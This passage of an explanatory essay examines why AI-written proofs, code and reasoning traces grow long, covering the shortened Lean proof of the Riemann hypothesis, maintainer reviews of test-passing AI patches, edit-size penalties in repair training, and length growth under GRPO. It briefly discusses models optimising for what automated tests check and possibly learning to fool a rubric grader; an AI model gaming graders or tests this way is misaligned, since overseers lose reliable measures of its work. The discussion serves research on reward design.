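Very little of the original proof was therefore dead code, but that doesn't mean the theorem required it. A proof can use every line and still take an unnecessarily long route, and the only way to shorten it then is to find a different route.

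### Unrolling the definitions

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a different route, written with Claude, in two editions, a compact one with about 76,000 lines of code and a readable one with about 300,000. Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but Jay quotes a short description. Sernau unrolled the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then rolled the definitions back up. This let him simplify across file boundaries. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that removed all the material related to Vandiver's conjecture.

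Suppose one file defines the "span" of a rectangle as twice its area and proves ten facts about spans, and another file halves every span to get areas. Neither file looks wasteful by itself. But when someone unrolls the definition by writing it out in full, the doubling and halving cancel, and facts about area that Mathlib already has can replace the ten facts about spans. Aryal used a similar procedure to measure repetition in OpenAI's library.

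The readable edition shares almost no text with the volunteers' version it replaced. Takamatsu and colleagues compared the community's copy of the readable edition with the volunteers' version. Only 47 of the copy's 26,018 declarations matched an earlier one, either in both name and statement or in a sufficiently long statement alone. Nine of the 47 were the main theorems and the definitions they require, which had to stay the same. Of the 5,507 declarations in the volunteers' version that at least a hundred other files had used, 17 survived.

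These counts compare text, so they don't measure how much of the mathematics was new. A lemma with a new name and reordered assumptions counts as a different lemma. According to its own documentation, the readable edition follows the original method, proves many steps by different arguments, and includes some background material that Sernau's team carried over and then rewrote.

The copy of the readable edition is shorter because it has only about a thirtieth as many declarations as the volunteers' version. The average length of a declaration barely changed, from 13.5 lines to 13.6. ProofOptimizer could not have shortened ByteDance's Olympiad proof this way, because it had to keep every lemma.

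The rewrite also did not get shorter by relying more on Mathlib, since each declaration used an average of 28.4 outside results, compared with 29.5 before. But the copy of the readable edition does use 412 items from a library called TauCeti, which the volunteers' version did not use. The line counts leave out whatever code supports those items, so they slightly overstate the saving.

### Reconciling the line counts

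Published figures for the reduction range from 36-fold to more than 200-fold, mostly because people counted different things.

| Version | Lines of code | Non-blank lines | All lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not published separately | 15.5 million | 17.4 million |
| Volunteers' version | not published separately | 12.9 million | 14.6 million |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | about 433,000 | about 477,000 |
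| Compact edition | about 76,000 | about 95,000 | 112,827 |

(The non-blank count for the readable edition comes from the community's copy, which is slightly longer.)

Jay's headline reduction of more than 99.5% compares only the code in the compact edition with all the lines of the original, which makes the original 229 times as long. Counting all lines in both makes it 154 times as long, close to Fukui's figure of 150. By Sernau's numbers, about 15 million lines against about 76,000, it is nearly 200 times as long. This is probably the fairest comparison of code with code, because only one of the original's files contained comments, so nearly all of the original's non-blank lines were code.

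The figure for the readable edition has the same problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) calls this edition roughly 58 times shorter than the original, but that compares its 300,000 lines of code with all 17.4 million lines of the original. Counting all lines in both versions makes it 36 times shorter.

The two editions prove the same theorems, and Sernau's team produced both, so comparing them shows what the team did differently to help people follow the proof. Comments and blank lines make up more than a third of the readable edition, but even without them it has about four times as much code as the compact one. The team wrote out far more of the proof as well as annotating it.

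In the volunteers' original version, all seven top-level groups of files depended on one another, so a reader could not finish any group before starting the rest. The readable edition separates a general library from the material specific to this proof. The specific part uses the library about 30,000 times, and the library never uses the specific part. The longest chain of dependencies between files fell from 147 steps to 47.

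No one has tested on readers whether these changes make the proof easier to understand, so that is still a matter of judgement. According to its documentation, the new proof has passed only machine checks, and no mathematician has read it through.

The compact edition is probably not the shortest possible proof either. Jay quotes a developer working alone with GPT-6.2 Sol, on a $100 subscription, who said he had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared. At that rate the full proof would have taken 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30% may have been the hardest part.

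### Explanations that stop at the same place

While some people were shortening the code, others tried to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, worked with Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide. He posted a 164-page version the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the guide as a work in progress. It covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from one main inequality and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so the inequality itself remains unproved in the guide.

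Holtz (2026) gives a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. She says in her abstract that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it relies on. McBurnett lists two other attempts: Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola wrote with Claude, in which he says which steps he takes on trust.

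Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide to the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), helps explain why Rubinstein and Holtz stop where they do. It divides the proof into one hard estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. Specialists can explain those two steps from existing knowledge, but they still depend on the Lean code for the estimate, which contains most of what is new.

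These gaps are less serious than gaps in an ordinary paper, because the kernels have checked a complete proof. But no kernel checks that each English hypothesis matches the Lean lemma it is supposed to summarise, so a reader who relies on Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses has to trust that he and his AI assistants summarised the lemmas correctly.

### Was the training to blame?

A correctness-only reward might explain the 17 million lines, but Alpöge's announcement doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the model, and several of his own decisions also affected the result.

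He released the code within a week of finding the proof. He said at the time that the argument might contain many odd and inefficient choices, and that he expected others to find short versions fairly quickly. Fukui recounts that he published only the Lean code because he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. A researcher in less of a hurry might have spent a month simplifying the proof before releasing it.

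The most widely repeated measure of the proof's length, Alpöge's mention of a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, was a joke. Three days later he admitted that he had used the Lean code to make the text as long as possible because he found big numbers funny, and that the real figure was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Jay had used the larger figure to estimate that the compact edition was equivalent to just under 1,300 pages of mathematics. The corrected figure gives about 310. The Lean code did have 17 million lines, but Alpöge also said he had been improvising a lot and "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

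Gaps in Mathlib account for some of the length. The rh-trim project found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them from established theories that weren't yet in Mathlib. A paper can cite such theories in a line, but a Lean proof has to include them. Sernau's team worked with nearly the same Mathlib and had to fill many of the same gaps, yet their readable edition was 36 times shorter. Missing background can therefore explain why the proof needed hundreds of thousands of lines, but not why it had 17 million.

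There is also some evidence that AI proofs tend to build up from basic tools where people would cite a later, more powerful theorem. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that each kind of proof cites and found this pattern across models and repeated runs. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on harder propositions. The study wasn't about Alpöge's proof, but a system that rebuilds results from basic tools will write a lot of code. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, had more than 13 million lines. Claude had worked largely by itself on that project, so Alpöge's haste and sense of humour can't fully explain why these proofs are so long.

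Claude also wrote the short version, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the reward alone. According to Jay, the project's documentation credits Claude with all of the Lean code and text, while Sernau and his colleagues supplied direction and suggestions. If Anthropic used a similar model both times, the training was roughly the same and the request was different. Sernau's team also had a finished proof to start from, which helped a great deal. They haven't said how much compute or how many attempts they used.

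Whatever Claude's training rewarded, the model could still write a proof 150 times shorter, but training may have left it with no inclination to do so unless asked. That would fit a reward for correctness alone, but it would equally fit a human assistant who had been asked for a complete proof by a deadline.

### Certainty and understanding

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them to certify the result. Buzzard told The Register, in a remark that McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". He did not dispute that the proof was correct, but complained that mathematicians had so far learned only one new fact from it.

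Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had already warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain (*Mathematics in the age of AI*, 2026). He divides work on a problem into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and it becomes part of the standard theory. Tao calls the last stage canonicalisation, which means restating the result in its natural generality, connecting it to neighbouring results and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers it the slowest stage, the hardest for AI to optimise, and the most valuable.

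Tao argues that mathematicians could once treat the first stage as a proxy for the rest, because solving a hard problem usually required a new technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. AI can break that connection by producing solutions without the later stages, as Goodhart's law would predict.

By Tao's standard, Sernau's compact edition is only a second proof. It is much shorter than the first, but shortening is a small part of canonicalisation. Tao also warns against judging an explanation by how smoothly it reads. In a paper by a person, an awkward remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks a place where the author struggled and the reader should slow down. An AI system can remove these signs, and a reward for readability could encourage it to do so, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from.

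David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, puts more weight on definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, written in April before the Riemann proof, Bessis (2026) described one of his best theorems. The hard part was suspecting that such a theorem existed and devising a language in which it was easy to state. Once he had the right definitions, the proof took only a few pages. Other mathematicians later used that language in a 700-page book. Bessis follows William Thurston in holding that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems alone.

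If Bessis is right, a new concept is the most useful thing to look for in Alpöge's proof, and line count is a poor guide to whether the proof contains one. In Sernau's method, for example, unrolling an unnecessary definition makes a proof shorter and clearer, but unrolling one that captures an important idea could save a few lines and hide the idea.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who has tried to formalise a proof of his own, argues that certainty is valuable even without understanding. He agrees that understanding matters and calls the present lack of it a debt. But he thinks mathematicians can come to understand the proof later, and that the theorem is no less true in the meantime. They can already take a result they know is correct and ask why a particular step works. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation, and those became unconditional as soon as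 the proof was accepted.

A rival proof shows why this certainty matters. Alessandro Masullo announced his own proof at the same time, in a 940-page paper he had written without AI. The paper was far easier to read than 17 million lines of code, and Landymore compares its length favourably with that of Alpöge's proof. But when about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett reports. They also found that the argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so it did not prove the theorem.

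History partly supports the view that first proofs are usually ugly and improve with time. Fukui describes how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check many cases. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, but it too relied on a computer. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and mathematicians are still writing a second version more than forty years after the first was announced. Proofs do get better, but it can take decades and may not produce the kind of explanation Buzzard wants.

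Fukui also says that methods spread only through minds, so no one can apply the new ideas elsewhere until someone understands them. However, according to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method within ten days of the release to a further version of the hypothesis, for whole families of number systems. The extension depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not yet formalised, and it isn't clear how well anyone at the company understood the argument. But it suggests that people working with AI can reuse a method before anyone has written a complete explanation of it.

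The Riemann hypothesis is also an unusually favourable case for the view that human understanding will follow a proof, because few other theorems attract as much attention. Researchers posted at least 89 preprints about the proof in its first six days. By November 27, contributors had 1,045 proposed changes to the shortened code awaiting review, many of them duplicates. Three mathematicians had suggested a public collaboration to write a human-readable proof. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can write them up, and most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release don't have nearly as many volunteers.

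## Code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain

Programmers have to revisit most programs, whereas mathematicians can use a theorem without reading its proof. Programmers fix faults, add features and adapt the code to other software, often long after its author has stopped working on it. Tangled code makes each of these jobs slower. Tests are also a weaker check than Lean's proof checker, because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive.

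### How tests decide the reward

A test runs code on an input and compares the result with the expected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verdict reward that is based on such tests and also fails code that exceeds a time limit. *CodeMidas* (2026) combines test results with GRPO to train coding agents, which are models that can open and edit files and run programs over many steps.

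Benchmarks score models in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that users reported in real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a set of edits). Some tests must change from failing to passing, which indicates that the patch fixed the problem, and others must keep passing, which indicates that it didn't break anything they cover.

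Tests can be too lenient or too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often wrote them to check one particular change, so they may reject a valid alternative. But even perfect tests would measure only behaviour, so they wouldn't detect a duplicated block, a branch that can never run, or a style that clashes with the rest of the project. They would also give a correct patch the same score whether it changed one line or rewrote sixty.

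Suppose that a calendar program needs the right ending for each day of the month, as in 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th. One solution in Python uses a general rule:

```python
def suffix(n):
    if n % 100 in (11, 12, 13):
        return "th"
    return {1: "st", 2: "nd", 3: "rd"}.get(n % 10, "th")
```

Here `n % 10` is the last digit of n and `n % 100` is the number formed by its last two digits. The last digit decides the ending, except that numbers ending in 11, 12 or 13 take "th". Another solution lists the exceptional days one by one:

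```python
def suffix(n):
    if n == 1:
        return "st"
    if n == 2:
        return "nd"
    if n == 3:
        return "rd"
    if n == 21:
        return "st"
    if n == 22:
        return "nd"
    if n == 23:
        return "rd"
    if n == 31:
        return "st"
    return "th"
```

Both functions are correct for all 31 days, so no test on a valid date can distinguish them. The second is not a case of specification gaming, in which a function would contain answers only for the days the tests check.

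Some people would find the second function easier to read, because every line is obvious. But if the program also has to number the 52 weeks of the year, the general rule already works, while the second function's list produces "32th" until someone adds seven more branches.

### What human reviewers rejected

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the first comparison, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of its attempts, the agent passed all of the developers' tests, which it could not see. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' official code.

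Four of those 15 patches passed the tests. One had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task. Four patches is a very small sample, and the people who made the estimates did not maintain the projects.

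METR also printed a human and an agent version of one function, which extracts part of a string without splitting emoji or accented characters. The agent's version is about twice as long. It checks the type of all three inputs, which the human version doesn't do, and it writes a new helper where the human version calls an existing one. It also contains a needless branch that checks whether a count is zero, which is impossible because the code sets the count to the number of breaks plus one.

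For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were human.

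The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Before the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were a third to a half of their test scores. Even after it, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

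Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, faults that the tests had missed. The rejected half therefore overstates how often maintainers turned down working code for its style alone. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

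The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. All five models are more than a year old. In the 2025 report, METR suggested that training on automatic scores might make models better at whatever a program can check than at the rest of the job. Neither study tested that explanation, because neither compared models that differed only in their rewards.

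### Agents that extend their own code

A reviewer sees one patch at a time, but poor structure causes more problems as later changes build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives a new specification and its earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. It never sees the tests. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. The tool must later handle JavaScript and C++, then more complex searches, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

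Orlanski and colleagues use two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one, and a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

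Erosion is the fraction of the total mass of all functions that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. The calendar example shows how this fraction can jump.

| Version of `suffix` | Lines | Complexity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| List of days | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| List extended to 52 weeks | 30 | 15 | 82 |

If the rest of the program consists of simple functions with a total mass of 100, erosion is zero with either of the first two versions. Extending the list pushes the function over the threshold and raises erosion to 82/182, or 45%.

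Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled each of seven command-line options with a nearly identical pair of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a helper.

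For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Erosion also increased over time in 53% of the open-source projects, but about five times more slowly than in the agents' code. This comparison is rough because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from sampled changes of any size. The 137 patterns could also bias the verbosity scores against agents, since Orlanski and colleagues designed them to catch waste typical of agents. But that bias can't explain the growth in verbosity, because the density of matches to the patterns rose by only 0.3% during the runs, while duplication nearly doubled.

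Most of this code wasn't fully correct. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how agents' code changes as they extend it than about code that is correct but badly organised.

The last row of the table suggests that GPT-5.5 could write much cleaner code when asked. Its erosion fell below the average for the open-source projects, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models that received such instructions, the code usually started cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without them. GPT-5.4's code instead improved over the course of the problems.

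### Twice the output and no more reversals

Evidence from one company looks more reassuring. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI. Over the same period, the share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly.

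A revert rate helps detect changes that cause obvious damage soon after release, because undoing them is often the quickest fix. If AI had produced many such changes, the rate would probably have risen. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after each AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

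But developers rarely revert working code for being badly organised. No one would revert the calendar function that lists its days, because it gives the right answers. Whoever extends it a year later will add branches or rewrite it, and the company's records will show an ordinary change. Reverting code also gets harder as other code comes to depend on it, so developers may patch an old fault instead of undoing the change that caused it.

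The rate also depends on someone noticing the fault. At this company, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in the changes it examined. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with traceable AI use and by 54% on the others.

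The number of problems can also grow while their share of output stays steady. In estimates by He and colleagues, AI use multiplied each developer's total output by 1.8, the number of reverts by 1.4 and the number of bug fixes by 2.6. The company's data weren't enough to tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

These results don't contradict METR's, because METR's reviewers judged patches as the models had left them, while the company's developers could correct AI-written code before submitting it. Neither source measures how long the next person takes to change the code, which matters most for maintenance. A controlled experiment that He and colleagues cite did measure this, and it found no penalty when new developers worked on code that others had written with AI assistance. They also cite an earlier study of open-source projects, in which adopting the AI code editor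 Cursor led to a lasting increase in complexity.

### Rewarding small changes

The clearest evidence that a correctness-only reward causes some of these problems comes from research on bug fixing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model with GRPO on the same data. They rewarded both copies for correct repairs, but also gave one a small penalty for large edits. The studies of Lean proofs lacked this kind of controlled comparison.

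The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. A repair counts as precise if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix. Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.

| Training | Python: correct | Python: precise | Verilog: correct | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
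| Correctness with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the correctness-only reward, the model fixed more Verilog bugs but made far fewer precise repairs. The covariance formula predicts this if complete rewrites pass more often than attempted small fixes. Training only for correctness on Python also reduced precise repairs in Verilog, from 36.4% of programs to 10.9%. The effect was weaker in a 3-billion-parameter model, whose rate of precise Python repairs stayed at about 34% while its total correct repairs rose sharply.

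One of the test programs was supposed to round 14.5 to 15 and −14.5 to −15, but it had the two rounding directions reversed. The model with the edit penalty fixed this by swapping two function names. The other model rewrote the whole program, and its version rounded −14.5 to −14.

The penalty that prevented this was tiny. An incorrect repair earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 − β·s,

where s lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for repairs that change more than the group's other correct repairs. The best setting used β = 0.05, so a correct repair never earned less than 0.95, and applied the penalty only when at least 80% of the group's attempts were correct. Such a small term can still have a large effect. When every attempt is correct, the penalty is the only source of differences between attempts, and GRPO magnifies them when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Raising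 β to 0.25 reduced the share of correct Python repairs from 91.2% to 88.8%.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, reached a similar result with a different model and a harsher reward. A working repair scores 0.1 − e and a failed one scores −0.2, where e is the size of the edit beyond the minimal fix, as a fraction of the code, so a working repair with e above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. The model trained on this reward had an average e of 0.050, compared with 0.189 for the model rewarded only for correctness, and it fixed slightly more bugs (78.2% against 73.5%). When the reward also penalized complexity, the code became more complex, perhaps because the complexity measure was too coarse for such small repairs.

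They also tested commercial models on repairing 400 short Python programs, each with one or two small bugs inserted. In one case the fix required changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and both versions passed the same tests. Much of the unnecessary code consisted of extra checks for unusual inputs, which a developer might sometimes want. But when three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, they nearly always found the one with less unnecessary code easier to review.

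Asking for restraint also helped. Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, which reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.3 percentage points. As with GPT-5.5's cleaner code and Claude's shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the models could do better than their default.

A reward for small edits suits bug fixing, where most of the existing code is right. It could do harm when an agent has to extend a badly designed program. If the calendar function needs to handle the number 32, the smallest edit is another two-line branch, although replacing the branches with a general rule would be better. Repeating that choice would produce the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to local repairs and exclude new features and redesigns.

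### Written criteria and refactoring

Another remedy is to have a model grade the work against a rubric, a set of written criteria. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare several possible next steps while an agent worked on a software problem, and choose the best one using four equally weighted criteria: following a recommended workflow, gaining useful information, planning well and avoiding errors. They then trained the agent only on runs whose final code passed the tests. It solved more new problems than an agent trained on runs selected by tests alone.

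Those criteria describe how the agent works, not whether its finished code is easy to maintain. An agent could follow the workflow and still write the list of days. The learned grader in *SWE-RM* (2025) raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified by three percentage points, but that share also measures correctness. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) comes closer to code quality because its criteria are written for each problem and can specify which function to change and what must stay the same. Developers could target maintainability directly by using maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches as criteria, though a model might learn to fool such a grader.

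Developers can also leave the reward alone and refactor the code afterwards, reorganising it without changing what it does. This is like shortening a finished proof, but riskier, because Lean's kernel rechecks the whole of a rewritten proof, while tests recheck only selected cases. Suppose a model replaces the list of days with a rule based on the last digit but forgets the exception for 11, 12 and 13. If the tests cover only the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 21st, the new function passes and the calendar shows "11st". Orlanski and colleagues cite research in which repeated refinement by language models introduced defects that tests missed. It is safer to run the old and new versions on many more inputs and compare the results. The calendar function needs only 31 comparisons, but most programs have far too many possible inputs to check them all.

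## Reasoning that grows longer, and penalties on length

A long proof or program mainly takes up the time of people who use it later, but a reasoning trace is also used by the model that writes it. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation on a problem. A model that has to give 347 × 28 immediately may get it wrong. If it first writes 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, it only has to add them to get 9,716. Training the model not to write those two steps could therefore make it get the answer wrong, even though deleting them after it has answered does no harm.

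*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can use tokens to check a useful constraint or to repeat a calculation without making progress.

### Longer traces in R1-Zero

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and formatting, but the model's average response grew throughout training, to thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. As its responses grew, R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

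One event in the training run supports this interpretation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward, so the extra length presumably let some attempts succeed that would otherwise have been cut off.

DeepSeek also did little to keep the model's style from drifting. It gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps it updated the policy that the penalty was measured against to the latest version. It applied the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This avoids the pressure against long responses that can arise in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplified.

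Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, questioned whether the longer traces reflected better reasoning. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but on nearly half of the questions where they could compare its responses, the ones in which it reconsidered were no more accurate than the others.

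Making a model write more doesn't necessarily help it, either. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding a small model for longer responses to try to improve its reasoning about images. The responses became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed.

A reward for correct answers can also shorten traces. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's responses shrank almost to nothing when it was trained with ordinary GRPO on questions about audio. We would expect this from selection if short responses earn the reward at least as often as long ones on such questions.

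### Dividing the loss by length

Liu and colleagues proposed that some of the growth came from the loss function. In GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* first published it, an output with advantage A and T tokens contributes

(1/T) × Σ ρ·A

to the objective, where the sum runs over the output's tokens. For each token, ρ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. (The full formula also limits the effect of large changes in ρ.) At the start of an update ρ equals 1, so each token has a weight of A/T. The table uses advantages before division by the standard deviation.

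| Answer | Length | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |
| Right | 100 tokens | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Right | 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | +0.0005 |

Because of the division by length, training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one, so the wrong answers the model still gives tend to be long. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

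The bias therefore doesn't easily explain why R1-Zero's right answers also grew longer. Liu and colleagues measured responses to questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while incorrect ones went from 1,039 to 8,206, so both grew about eightfold. Habits learned from long wrong answers could have spread to right ones, since the same parameters produce both. R1-Zero also solved harder questions than the base model could, and these probably needed longer solutions. But the figures look more like the result of a general change in style than of a bias that affects only wrong answers.

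It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's own training had this bias. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a whole and doesn't divide by its length.

Liu and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides every output's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

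Both explanations therefore seem partly right, since some of the growth accompanied real improvement and some came from the loss. Dr. GRPO removes two things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. However, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers separate support by comparing two versions of a simpler training method. The version that used both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that used only right answers.

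Liu and colleagues found the same problem outside GRPO. All five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked include the division, although PPO's published formula doesn't.

Without the division, length depends on which attempts succeed. *Cliff* (2026) concludes that GRPO encourages longer outputs if and only if the correct attempts are longer than the incorrect ones. To see why, give every token its output's full advantage and add up the results. If k of N attempts are right, with an average length of L₁, and the rest are wrong, with an average length of L₀, the total is

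k(N − k)/N × (L₁ − L₀).

This is N times the covariance between length and reward, which also appears in Price's equation.

### Training on problems the model can't solve

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute longer outputs to the loss, but they consider Liu and colleagues' argument incomplete because a longer output has more terms in the sum as well as a larger denominator. Their explanation concerns the token that ends an output. When an answer is wrong, training makes all its tokens less likely, including the last, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. When an answer is right, the model becomes more likely to stop where it did. Both arguments predict that training on wrong answers makes outputs longer.

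The effect is easiest to calculate for PPO. Under a common setting, the credit or blame for the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token counted back from the end, so over a long output it adds up to about 1/0.05 = 20 times the reward. If the program then divides by the number of tokens T, the average loss for a reward r is roughly −20r/T, ignoring errors in PPO's estimates of future reward. With a reward of −0.5, a wrong answer has a loss of about 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000 tokens, so the model can lower its loss by making wrong answers longer.

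Fatemi and colleagues tested this with four olympiad problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The model had never solved any of them, even in extensive sampling, and every attempt received a reward of −0.5. During training its responses grew longer and its loss fell, although longer responses earned no more reward.

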